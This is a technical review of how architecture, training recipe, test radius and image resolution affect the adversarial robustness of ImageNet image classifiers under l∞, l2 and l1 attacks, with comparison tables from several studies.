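Bai and colleagues couldn't train the two networks identically, so the l2 gap might come from the training recipe. They trained the ResNet with stochastic gradient descent and little augmentation, and the transformer with AdamW (an optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter) and strong augmentation. Adversarial training of the ResNet collapsed with AdamW and was unstable with strong augmentation. The transformer learned with the ResNet's recipe, but its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%.

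Croce and Hein managed to train the ResNet-50 with AdamW by starting from a network that already classified clean images well. After 100 epochs with two attack steps, it scored 36.7% under l∞ and 18.9% under l2, close to the original's scores. The optimiser therefore doesn't explain the gap. Heavy augmentation remains a possible but weak cause, since it added only 2.8 points to a ViT-S's l2 score in later experiments by Singh and colleagues.

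### Training choices that separate the two scores

Those experiments changed one part of the recipe at a time and used small models to save computation. Each cell below gives percent accuracy at l∞ ε = 4/255, then at l2 ε = 2.

| Training, each row adding to the one above | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops, 50 epochs | 37.1 / 28.9 | 37.6 / 40.2 | 31.8 / 35.5 | 34.4 / 39.2 |
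| Start from a clean-trained network | 41.6 / 42.4 | 42.2 / 42.4 | 39.1 / 34.5 | 44.3 / 47.1 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 / 38.1 | 47.5 / 47.8 | 39.2 / 37.3 | 44.0 / 47.1 |
| 300 epochs | 48.6 / 38.0 | 49.5 / 48.4 | 44.0 / 37.5 | 48.1 / 50.4 |

Heavy augmentation raises the l∞ score of the patch-stem ConvNeXt-T by 4.9 points but lowers its l2 score by 4.3. Longer training raises the l∞ scores of both patch-stem models and leaves their l2 scores almost unchanged. With a convolutional stem, neither heavy augmentation nor longer training lowers the l2 score.

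The stem's effect also depends on training. It gives ConvNeXt-T an 11-point l2 advantage when training starts from random weights, but the advantage disappears when both versions start from clean-trained weights. Adding heavy augmentation then brings back a gap of nearly ten points. The patch stem therefore doesn't cause poor l2 accuracy by itself, at least in ConvNeXt-T. The table gives one result per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight.

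Models from other groups vary just as much within one architecture. A patch-stem ConvNeXt-T that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues trained with light augmentation scores 44.4% under l∞ and 45.3% under l2. The fully trained version from Singh and colleagues is 4.2 points better under l∞ and 7.3 points worse under l2. Three patch-stem ViT-S models behave in the same uneven way:

| ViT-S trained by | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 |
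|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 36.6 | 41.4 |
| EasyRobust toolkit | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Singh and colleagues | 44.0 | 37.5 |

The model that is least robust under l∞ is the most robust under l2. Under l2, the EasyRobust ViT-S scores 13 points below the ConvNeXt-T from Debenedetti and colleagues, so being a transformer doesn't guarantee good transfer between norms.

### The stem in ViT-S

For ViT-S, Singh and colleagues replace the patch stem with four 3 × 3 convolutions, each followed by normalisation and GELU. Each convolution halves the image's side length, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14, so the transformer still receives 14 × 14 tokens. This adds 3.3% more parameters and 8.1% more operations. After 300 epochs, it raises robust accuracy by 4.1 points under l∞, 12.9 under l2 and 11.6 under l1.

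They also tried other convolutional designs, training each for 50 epochs with a new stem that started from random weights.

| Stem of ViT-S | Clean | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 | l1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 patches | 65.1 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Four 3 × 3 layers, doubling in width | 68.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
| Four 3 × 3 layers, narrow until the last | 64.8 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| Two 7 × 7 layers, each shrinking the side fourfold | 64.5 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 32.3 |
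| The same two steps plus two layers at full token width and half of it | 64.6 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |

All the convolutional stems score between 45% and 47% under l2, while their l∞ scores range from 39.3% to 43.3%. The last design ties with the patch stem under l∞ and has slightly lower clean accuracy, but it scores 8.4 points higher under l2 and twice as high under l1. Better l∞ robustness or better classification therefore doesn't explain the l2 gain.

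The stem design matters more for ConvNeXt-T, whose original stem processes 4 × 4 pixel patches. Replacing the patches with overlapping 7 × 7 filters barely changes the l2 score, from 38.1% to 38.4%. Spreading the downsampling over two layers, with a 7 × 7 filter in the first, gives 38.8%. Shrinking that first filter to 5 × 5 raises the score to 44.2%, and 3 × 3 raises it to 47.8%. In this network, neither overlap nor gradual downsampling was enough without a small first filter. But the difference between 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 nearly vanished when Singh and colleagues first trained both versions fully on clean images. Filter size also can't be the whole explanation, because 7 × 7 filters work well in ViT-S.

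The gain is much smaller in the larger transformers, as the results after 50 epochs with the same adversarial training recipe show:

| Model | l∞, patch → conv. stem | l2, patch → conv. stem |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (22 million parameters) | 39.2 → 44.0 | 37.3 → 47.1 |
| ViT-M (39 million) | 47.2 → 48.8 | 49.0 → 50.6 |
| ViT-B (87 million) | 50.0 → 52.6 | 52.1 → 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T (29 million) | 46.5 → 47.5 | 38.1 → 47.8 |
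| ConvNeXt-S (50 million) | 52.3 → 52.4 | 43.8 → 50.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B (89 million) | 54.3 → 54.4 | 48.5 → 50.1 |

In ViT-B, the stem adds 2.2 points under l2 and lowers the l1 score by 1.9. Model size could explain this, since the larger patch-stem transformers already do well under l2, but its effect can't be separated from that of initialisation because the three transformers started from clean networks with different training histories. ViT-S used DeiT weights, ViT-M used DeiT III weights, and ViT-B used weights from a third recipe. In the small-model experiments, the starting network had a large effect on l2 accuracy.

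### Candidate explanations for the transformer's transfer

Attention, the most obvious difference between a ViT and a convolutional network, is not necessary for good transfer to l2. Singh and colleagues come close to testing this with an isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which cuts the image into 16 × 16 patches and keeps the same number of tokens throughout, as a ViT does, but uses convolutions in place of attention. After the full recipe with a patch stem, it scores 44.2% under l∞ and 36.6% under l2, almost the same as ViT-S. With a convolutional stem, it reaches 49.2% under l2, against 50.4% for ViT-S.

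ViT-S may still have an advantage under l2 when training is short. With a patch stem, random initialization and basic augmentation, the two models tie at about 32% robust accuracy under l∞, but ViT-S leads by 35.5% to 20.8% under l2. Starting from a clean-trained network removes this advantage.

*Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives a more specific account based on attention. It compares 20 adversarially trained architectures and finds that transformers are often more robust across different lp attacks. It also offers a theoretical argument that attention blocks lead to sparser weights (more of them near zero), which improves generalisation to other attacks. According to Singh and colleagues, those experiments used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. None of the ImageNet comparisons here varies the sparsity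 of a ViT-B while holding everything else fixed, so the explanation is a conjecture for these models.

Croce and Hein tested the effect of dividing images into patches by changing a ResNet-50 one component at a time. They trained each version for only 16 epochs with one-step attacks and tested it on 1,000 images.

| Version | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 29.6 | 13.6 |
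| Patch stem | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Patch stem and GELU | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9 | 29.5 |

The patch stem more than doubles the l2 score and barely changes the l∞ score. The effect persists with longer training. After 100 epochs, a GELU ResNet-50 with a patch stem and depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, scores 34.2% under l2, compared with 18.9% for the retrained ordinary version.

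A patch stem helps here and hurts in the later experiments because it is compared with different stems. Here the alternative is the ordinary ResNet-50 stem, a single 7 × 7 convolution and a pooling step, while in the later experiments it is a chain of small convolutional filters. *Robust Principles* (2023), a study of convolutional networks, finds the same ranking under l∞ PGD at radius 4/255, where patches improve on the ResNet-50 baseline and a convolutional stem that postpones downsampling improves on patches. The paper also varies stride and overlap separately. Using 2 × 2 patches instead of 4 × 4 adds only 0.23 points, but an l∞ test can't explain a gain under l2.

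The reason patches should help under l2 is less clear. Croce and Hein conjecture that a patch stem acts as a form of dimensionality reduction because it processes separate groups of pixel values. With fewer effective dimensions, √d is smaller and the two threat models are more alike, so training against one would help more against the other.

Later results make this hard to accept as it stands. Convolutional stems, whose filters overlap, transfer better than separate patches. The patch map also doesn't reduce the number of values in ViT-B, where it turns 768 numbers into a token of 768, or in ConvNeXt-B, where it turns 48 into 128. Any reduction would have to come from directions that the trained map nearly ignores. One could check this by examining the map's singular values, which measure how strongly it passes on each direction.

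Layer Scale, a learned multiplier on each block's output, lowers ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by 7.2 points under l2 and raises it by only 1.4 under l∞. When Croce and Hein added another ConvNeXt feature, blocks that are wider in the middle than at their ends, l2 robust accuracy fell from 39.3% to 28.9%. Both drops exceed the margin of error of about four points for 1,000 images. Part of ConvNeXt's weaker transfer may therefore come from these details rather than from convolution itself, although neither test used the full training recipe.

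A more concentrated gradient would also fit the pattern, but neither Croce and Hein nor Singh and colleagues report gradient norms for their models. Singh and colleagues say it is an open question why the stem affects l1 and l2 accuracy.

### Do attacks in an unseen norm need large local changes?

Training against l∞ 4/255 exposes a model only to perturbations that change each value by at most 4/255, so an unseen attack might succeed by changing a few values by much more. When an image withstands every perturbation in the l∞ ball but falls to an l2 attack, the successful perturbation must change at least one value by more than 4/255.

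For the ConvNeXt-B from Liu and colleagues, AutoAttack failed under l∞ but succeeded under l2 on at least 557 of the 5,000 images. Unless the l∞ attack missed a successful perturbation, each of those l2 perturbations changed at least one value by more than the l∞ limit of 4/255. They need not be very local, since even a random perturbation of l2 norm 2 changes about 350 values by more than that.

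Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested the idea for l1. They kept a total budget but also capped the change to each value, with caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. On ImageNet the main l1 budget was 20, enough to move twenty values across the full range. With a cap of 4/255, an attacker must change at least 1,275 values to use the whole budget. They looked for the tightest cap at which an attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate, counting only images the model classified correctly before the attack.

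Ordinarily trained models needed no large local changes. In all 18 combinations of attack and model, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough, and the median attack kept 97% of its success. For a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet:

| Attack | Success, no cap | Tightest sufficient cap | Success at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD for l1 | 63.5% | 4/255 | 67.3% |
| SLIDE, which changes only the values with the steepest gradients | 71.1% | 8/255 | 68.3% |
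| FMN, a minimum-distance attack | 76.0% | 16/255 | 74.0% |

APGD succeeds more often with the cap than without it, reaching 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 compared with 63.5% uncapped. The uncapped attacker may use every capped perturbation, so its search must have missed many that work, and the 63.5% understates how vulnerable the model is.

The attack also has to stay within the cap at every step. In a check on CIFAR-10, clipping finished APGD perturbations to 16/255 cut the success rate to 46.7%, while an attack that applied the same cap throughout reached 92.2%. The clipping result alone would have wrongly suggested that successful attacks need large local changes.

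The result for a model trained against l∞ is less clear. Shirian and colleagues attacked XCiT-S12, a small transformer with some convolutional layers, on 731 ImageNet images. APGD fooled it on 20.8% of them without a cap, and its success rate was below 95% of that figure at every cap, including 64/255. SLIDE fooled it on 6.0% without a cap, and that rate did not drop with a cap of 4/255.

The two attacks may have succeeded on different images. Every perturbation capped at 4/255 falls within the threat model used in training, but in tests by Singh and colleagues, full l∞ attacks at that radius still fooled XCiT-S12 on about 42% of the images it had classified correctly. SLIDE's roughly 44 successes could be among those images. APGD's additional successes would then include some that depend on larger changes, as the idea predicts. The evidence is weak, though, because APGD fooled the model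 on about 152 images, so losing eight of them at 64/255 would be enough to miss the 95% threshold. With one run per image, the search could vary by that much from run to run.

The l1 norm also favours concentrated changes more than l2 does. To first order, an l1 attacker gains most by using the whole budget on the input value with the steepest gradient, whereas an l2 attacker gains most by changing all values in proportion to their gradients. Large local changes should therefore matter less under l2 than under l1.

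Croce and Hein's patch-attack results are consistent with this. Their 100-epoch ConvNeXt-T and the ViT-S from Bai and colleagues are about equally robust to arbitrary changes within a 16 × 16 patch, at 21.9% and 21.4%, but ViT-S leads by 9.5 points under l2. Weakness against large local changes can't explain that lead by itself. Running the l2 attack on ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B with the same series of caps would measure how much of their difference depends on such changes.

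## One classifier at several radii and image resolutions

Singh and colleagues used one radius per norm and 224 × 224-pixel images in their main comparison. They also tested one of their most robust networks, the ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem trained for 250 epochs, at four l∞ radii and five image sizes. They had trained it only on 224-pixel images and at an l∞ radius of 4/255. Each cell gives percent accuracy, measured under AutoAttack in every row except the first.

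| l∞ test radius | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

### One radius is one point on a curve

At 224 pixels, the same network scores 66.9% at a radius of 2/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. The drop from each row to the next is the share of images whose nearest adversarial example, as far as AutoAttack could find, lies between the two radii: 9.0% within 2/255, 10.8% between 2/255 and 4/255, 12.3% between 4/255 and 6/255, and 13.4% between 6/255 and 8/255.

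Around 4/255, the score falls by five to six points for each extra 1/255. Testing this network at 3/255 instead of 4/255 would therefore raise its score by about five points, which is also the gap between first and twelfth place on RobustBench's ImageNet list.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting a classifier's error rate under attack as a function of the radius ε. The curve starts at the clean error and rises with ε. Subtracting the error rate from one gives the robust accuracy at each radius.

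Two such curves can cross. Suppose we test two models on the same ten images. Model A labels eight correctly, and the nearest adversarial examples for those eight are at distances of 3, 4.5, 5, 5, 5.5, 6.5, 7 and 7.5 (in units of 1/255). Model B labels seven correctly, with distances of 1, 2.5, 3, 7, 9, 10 and 11.5.

| l∞ radius | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 80% | 70% |
| 2/255 | 80% | 60% |
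| 4/255 | 70% | 40% |
| 6/255 | 30% | 40% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 30% |

Model A's robust accuracy is 30 points higher than Model B's at a radius of 4/255 and 30 points lower at 8/255. For Model A, every image is a moderate distance from being misclassified, while for Model B, each image is either very close or far away.

With a single set of weights, the ConvNeXt-B has higher robust accuracy on 320-pixel images than on 224-pixel images up to 4/255, and lower robust accuracy from 6/255. The ranking of different networks also changes with the radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ran AutoAttack on ten adversarially trained ImageNet models at a range of l∞ radii, using 1,000 images, and found that every model moved by at least two places in the ranking. At 4/255, the model listed as Rodriguez-Munoz scores 53.9% and the one listed as Chen scores 45.2%, but their order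 reverses at larger radii.

### Whole curves or one agreed radius?

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue that comparisons should always use whole curves of robust accuracy against radius. Of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness they examined from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single radius. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network with ordinary adversarial training had 62% robust accuracy at 1/255, the highest among four robust training methods. At 8/255 it had 8%, the lowest of the four, while a network trained with a different robust loss had 27%. They also prove that, for any two separate sets of radii, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other is more robust at every radius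 in the second.

A curve can also show whether training has fitted one radius too closely. A training method might push each image's nearest adversarial example just past the benchmark's radius, which would raise the score without making the model much harder to fool. On two small datasets of digits and clothing, Risse and colleagues found that the slope of the curve changed at about the training radius, which may be a sign of such overfitting. The ConvNeXt-B shows no sign of this. Its accuracy falls slightly more with each 2/255 increase in radius, with no sudden drop after 4/255, although measurements 2/255 apart could miss a narrow bend in the curve.

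The main argument for an agreed radius is that it makes results comparable. RobustBench can rank models from many groups because it tests them all at 4/255, and it could not include results reported only at 3/255 and 5/255. Fixing the radius in advance also stops authors from choosing the one that makes their model look best. When two curves cross, someone still has to decide which radii matter. Risse and colleagues accept this, but want the decision to depend on the data instead of habit.

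Scionis and colleagues try to avoid the decision by ranking models on the area under the curve. They divide each area by that of an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best model in the pool, but this doesn't change the ranking. The area is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example found, counting images the model misclassifies without an attack as zero. The Rodriguez-Munoz model leads by a single image at 4/255 but ranks fourth by area. However, the average gives large and small radii the same weight, and it can completely hide a crossing between two curves. Models A and B, for example, would tie because both have an average distance of 4.4/255.

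The other argument for testing at one radius is that it takes less computation. The table for the ConvNeXt-B took twenty AutoAttack runs. Minimum-distance attacks need less computation to cover many radii because one search per image gives the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues combine several of these attacks under a fixed limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. AutoAttack used between 2,794 and 5,347 queries per image on their ten ImageNet models at the single radius of 4/255. Even at the highest limit, the whole curve therefore takes only about two to four times as many queries as AutoAttack uses at one radius. However, these combinations use only gradient-based attacks, so they can overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients.

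A curve of robust accuracy against radius includes the value at the agreed radius, so publishing the curve still allows comparison with other results. Since attacks that need less compute are available, there is little reason not to report both the curve and that value.

#### AutoAttack's l2 scores may be too high

The choice of attack also affects comparisons between norms. At l∞ 4/255, the 12,000-query combination of lower-compute attacks gives results close to AutoAttack's on the strongest ImageNet models, but at l2 3 it finds many adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

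| Model, as listed by Scionis and colleagues | l∞ 4/255, AutoAttack | l∞ 4/255, combination | l2 3, AutoAttack | l2 3, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Munoz | 53.9 | 54.1 | 20.3 | 15.5 |
| Singh (I4) | 51.3 | 51.3 | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| Singh (I9) | 53.8 | 54.0 | 31.6 | 27.4 |
| Singh (I10) | 53.0 | 53.1 | 31.4 | 27.5 |

Using AutoAttack in both norms therefore doesn't guarantee equally tight bounds. For these four models, the l2 scores from AutoAttack are at least three to five points too high. The error may be smaller or larger at l2 radius 2, which the base-size comparison uses. It is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points, but it could explain a two-point lead under l2.

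#### Curves in two norms

For a linear classifier, the l∞ and l2 curves have the same shape. Göpfert and colleagues show that each image's l2 distance to the decision boundary is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times its l∞ distance, where w is the weight vector, so changing the norm only rescales the horizontal axis.

However, each classifier has its own stretch factor, so the robust accuracy curves of two linear classifiers may cross in one norm and not in the other, as Risse and colleagues point out. For two-pixel images, a classifier with weights (1, 1) has l2 distances √2 times its l∞ distances, while a classifier with weights (1, 0) has the same distances in both norms. If the l∞ distances on two images are 3 and 6 for the first classifier and 4 and 5 for the second, their curves cross. Under l2, the first classifier's distances become 4.2 and 8.5 while the second's stay at 4 and 5, so the first's curve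 never falls below the second's.

When the decision boundary is curved, there may be no fixed factor for converting between l2 and l∞ radii, even for a single classifier. Göpfert and colleagues place points at an l2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The l2 error jumps from 0 to 100% at that radius, while the l∞ error rises in steps because the points' l∞ distances vary. Measuring a vision transformer's robust accuracy across all l∞ radii therefore can't replace testing it under l2.

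### Training for 8/255

The radius in a robustness claim may refer to training, testing or both. The ConvNeXt-B that scores 30.4% at 8/255 was trained at 4/255. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained several sizes of the XCiT transformer at 8/255 from the start. Singh and colleagues took networks already trained at 4/255 and trained them for another 25 epochs at 8/255. The ResNet-50 comes from Hadi Salman and colleagues.

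| Model | Training at 8/255 | Clean, trained for 4/255 | Clean, trained for 8/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | From the start | 65.9 | 54.9 | 19.7 |
| XCiT-S12 | From the start | 72.3 | 63.5 | 25.0 |
| XCiT-L12 | From the start | 73.8 | 69.2 | 28.7 |
| ViT-S, conv. stem | Fine-tuned | 72.6 | 67.5 | 28.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | Fine-tuned | 72.7 | 68.6 | 29.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | Fine-tuned | 75.3 | 71.7 | 33.2 |

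Every model loses clean accuracy with the larger training radius, from 3.6 points for ConvNeXt-B to 11.0 for ResNet-50. In both families with two sizes, the larger model loses less: 4.6 points for XCiT-L12 against 8.9 for XCiT-S12, and 3.6 for ConvNeXt-B against 4.1 for ConvNeXt-T. This fits what Mądry and colleagues found, that resisting stronger attacks takes more capacity, although two pairs are not much evidence. Fine-tuning may also reduce clean accuracy less than training for 8/255 from the start. The fine-tuned ViT-S matches XCiT-L12 at 8/255, within sampling error, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

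Training at 8/255 improves robust accuracy at that radius surprisingly little. The ConvNeXt-B that never trained beyond 4/255 scores 30.4% at 8/255, more than every model in the table except the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B, which scores 2.8 points higher but has 4.2 points less clean accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because fine-tuning started from a 50-epoch version of the network, not the 250-epoch one. Since the fine-tuned network is less accurate on clean images and more accurate at 8/255, the two accuracy curves must cross somewhere below 8/255. Singh and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned network's score at the standard radius of 4/255, so it might be better or worse than the original there.

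Training at the larger radius is also harder. A one-step attack worked for training XCiT-S12 at 4/255 but led to label leaking at 8/255, so Debenedetti and colleagues had to use two steps. In label leaking, a network learns to infer the correct label from the pattern of the perturbation. With the heavy augmentation usual for transformers, training at 8/255 failed until they raised the radius gradually over the first epochs.

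With such a warm-up, models with the same final training radius can have trained on different perturbations. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, a 20-epoch warm-up raised a very small XCiT's accuracy under APGD from 30.5% to 34.9% and its clean accuracy from 48.5% to 56.1%. On the full dataset, a 10-epoch warm-up raised XCiT-S12's accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.7 points.

The training radius can change which of two networks is better. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 with GELU from Bai and colleagues beats Salman's ReLU version by 35.5% to 33.2%. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained a GELU ResNet-50 for 8/255 with the same setup, it did worse than Salman's ReLU network for that radius.

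### More pixels at test time

To test at a higher resolution, Singh and colleagues enlarge the photograph and crop the same central portion, so the network sees the same scene in more pixels. A ViT with 16-pixel patches then receives 256 tokens from a 256-pixel image, instead of 196 from a 224-pixel image. Its learned position vectors no longer match the patch grid, so Singh and colleagues interpolate the vectors. They don't retrain any of the networks.

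They tried image sizes from 192 to 384 pixels with a quick attack, chose the best size for each model, and ran AutoAttack at that size. The figures in brackets are gains over the results at 224 pixels.

| Model | Best size | Clean | l∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, patch stem | 256 | 69.9 (+0.7) | 44.2 (+0.2) |
| ViT-S, conv. stem | 288 | 73.7 (+1.2) | 49.3 (+1.2) |
| ViT-B, conv. stem | 256 | 76.6 (+0.3) | 55.8 (+1.1) |
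| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, patch stem | 288 | 71.2 (+2.2) | 46.4 (+2.2) |
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 256 | 72.4 (0.0) | 49.4 (+0.8) |
| ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | 256 | 76.9 (+1.0) | 57.3 (+1.2) |

The gains are small. For the ViT-B, a gain of 1.1 points on 5,000 shared images exceeds the sampling margin only if the two resolutions give different outcomes on fewer than about 16% of the images, which is plausible. If the same images were used to choose the best resolution and to report its accuracy, that choice also biases the scores upward. Still, every model did best above its training resolution, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

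The ViT-B's clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, too little to fully account for its gain in robust accuracy. The share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack also rose, from 71.6% to 72.8%.

Higher resolution gives an l∞ attacker more freedom, and for the ConvNeXt-B this starts to matter as the radius grows. An attack at 2/255 lowers the model's accuracy by 9.0 points at 224 pixels and 8.8 at 320, while an attack at 8/255 lowers it by 45.5 points at 224 and 49.3 at 320. At 4/255, robust accuracy is 0.5 points higher at 320 pixels than at 224, because the higher clean accuracy still outweighs the stronger attack. At 8/255, it is 2.5 points lower.

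At 2/255, the l∞ attack does no more damage at 320 pixels than at 224. First-order theory, which should work best at small radii, predicts about 1.4 times as much damage at 320 if the l1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to the image side. The result agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which strong adversarial training removed this growth.

#### Resolution under l2

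Under l2, the result depends on how the radius changes with resolution. Singh and colleagues scaled it by the √d rule, from 2 at 224 pixels to 2.29 at 256 and 3.43 at 384, and found only marginal gains in l2 robust accuracy. The models with a convolutional stem stayed stable even at much higher resolutions. This test used the quick attack on 1,000 images, so it could not have settled differences of about a point.

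They didn't report results with the radius held at 2. Above 224 pixels, robust accuracy at radius 2 would be at least as high as at the rescaled radius, because the ball of radius 2 lies inside the rescaled one. A paper that raises the resolution and keeps the l2 radius at 2 could therefore report a gain that comes partly from a weaker attack.

### Comparing two published scores

Before comparing robust accuracies from different papers, a reader has to check the norm, test radius, training radius, resolution and pixel scale. The ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem shows how much each can matter:

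| Setting | Change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | l∞ 4/255 to l2 2 | 56.1% to 49.1% |
| Test radius | l∞ 4/255 to 6/255 | 56.1% to 43.8% |
| Training radius | 4/255 to 8/255, both tested at 8/255 | 30.4% to 33.2% |
| Resolution | 224 to 256 pixels, at l∞ 4/255 | 56.1% to 57.3% |
| Pixel scale | 4/255 applied to normalised values by mistake | 56.1% to about 72% |

The last figure is an estimate. The mistake leaves the attacker with a radius of about 0.9/255 on the original scale, and linear interpolation between the clean score and the score at 2/255 gives 72% at that radius.

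A mismatch in the test radius is easy to overlook under l2, where both 2 and 3 are common. Scionis and colleagues test at radius 3 and list three networks from Singh and colleagues at 31.4% to 34.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In the main comparison of the original paper, which uses radius 2, all of Singh and colleagues' own networks score at least 36.6%.

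## Models trained or certified for l2

Every adversarially trained ImageNet network discussed so far was trained on l∞ attacks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on both l2 attacks, at nine radii from 0.01 to 5, and l∞ attacks, at five radii. They found that robust networks are often better starting points for other image tasks than standard networks. Because they used the same recipe for both attack types, their results can also be used to compare the downsides of l2 and l∞ training.

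### The cost in clean accuracy

Salman and colleagues trained each network from random weights for 90 epochs, with three attack steps per batch. The cells give percent accuracy on unmodified images.

| Network | Ordinary training | l2 1 | l2 3 | l2 5 | l∞ 2/255 | l∞ 4/255 | l∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 62.3 | 53.1 | 45.6 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 42.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 | 69.1 | 63.9 | 54.5 |
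| ResNet-50, double width | 77.0 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 60.9 | 72.4 | 68.4 | 60.8 |

Training at l2 radius 3 lowers clean accuracy about as much as training at l∞ 4/255 (13.0 and 11.9 points, respectively, for the ResNet-50). Linear interpolation between the l2 columns puts the l2 radius with the same loss as l∞ 4/255 at about 3.2 for ResNet-18, 2.7 for ResNet-50 and 2.5 for the wider version. These radii are well below 4.9, where the two attacks would do equal first-order damage if the gradient were Gaussian. However, they are based on the clean accuracy lost through training, not the damage an attack does, and they differ between networks.

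Larger networks lose less clean accuracy when trained for l2 robustness. At l2 3, a ResNet-50 of quadruple width loses 8.2 points, while ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, loses 21.4. Training at very small radii barely lowers clean accuracy, and the ResNet-50 still has 75.6% at l2 0.05.

### An l2-trained ResNet-50 under both norms

MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library for training and testing robust networks, includes a ResNet-50 trained at l2 3. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD falls steadily as the test radius grows:

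| l2 test radius | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained at l2 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 76.1 | 57.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 54.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 50.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 35.1 |

Robust accuracy falls by seven to eight points for each extra unit of radius, and by about eight between the two common test radii, 2 and 3. Accuracy also depends on the training recipe. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 has the same architecture and training radius as MadryLab's but 4.9 points more clean accuracy. MadryLab did no tuning for adversarial training and expected tuning to add a few points of robust accuracy.

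In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested this network and its l∞-trained counterpart in three norms. They used an l1 radius of 255, more than three times the 75 that Singh and colleagues used.

| ResNet-50 from MadryLab | Clean | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 | l1 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at l∞ 4/255 | 62.9 | 29.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
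| Trained at l2 3 | 58.7 | 25.0 | 40.5 | 14.0 |

For this architecture, l2 training transfers to l∞ much better than l∞ training transfers to l2. The l2-trained network is 4.8 points behind the l∞-trained one under l∞, but 22.8 points ahead of it under l2. Croce and Hein see l2 as an intermediate case between l1 and l∞, and the l2-trained network's partial robustness to l1 fits this view.

The result may not hold for transformers, since l∞ training gives a ViT-S more than 40% accuracy at an l2 budget of 2, which leaves much less room for an asymmetry. Measuring any asymmetry would require training the same transformer from scratch under each norm.

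Croce and Hein ran two versions of APGD instead of the full AutoAttack because these two had given accurate results on adversarially trained networks in earlier tests. Their scores for networks from other groups nearly match those from their 1,000-image architecture study, so they probably used about 1,000 images here too, which gives a margin of error of about three points. The l2 scores may also be several points too high, as Scionis and colleagues found for AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 3.

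### One epoch of training in another norm

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so Croce and Hein tested whether a network that is robust in one norm can quickly become robust in another. They trained finished networks adversarially in the new norm for one epoch (one pass through the training images). Each batch used five attack steps for l∞ or l2 and fifteen for l1. The learning rate started at 0.01, or 0.0005 for XCiT-S, and fell tenfold after each third of the epoch. An epoch took about 6 hours for l∞ or l2 and 20 hours for l1.

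Two of the networks are small transformers first trained for l∞: DeiT-S, from Bai and colleagues, and XCiT-S, from Debenedetti.

| Network | Clean | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 | l1 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, trained for l∞ | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 3.1 |
| After one epoch for l2 | 66.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| After one epoch for l1 | 61.0 | 23.9 | 42.9 | 30.1 |
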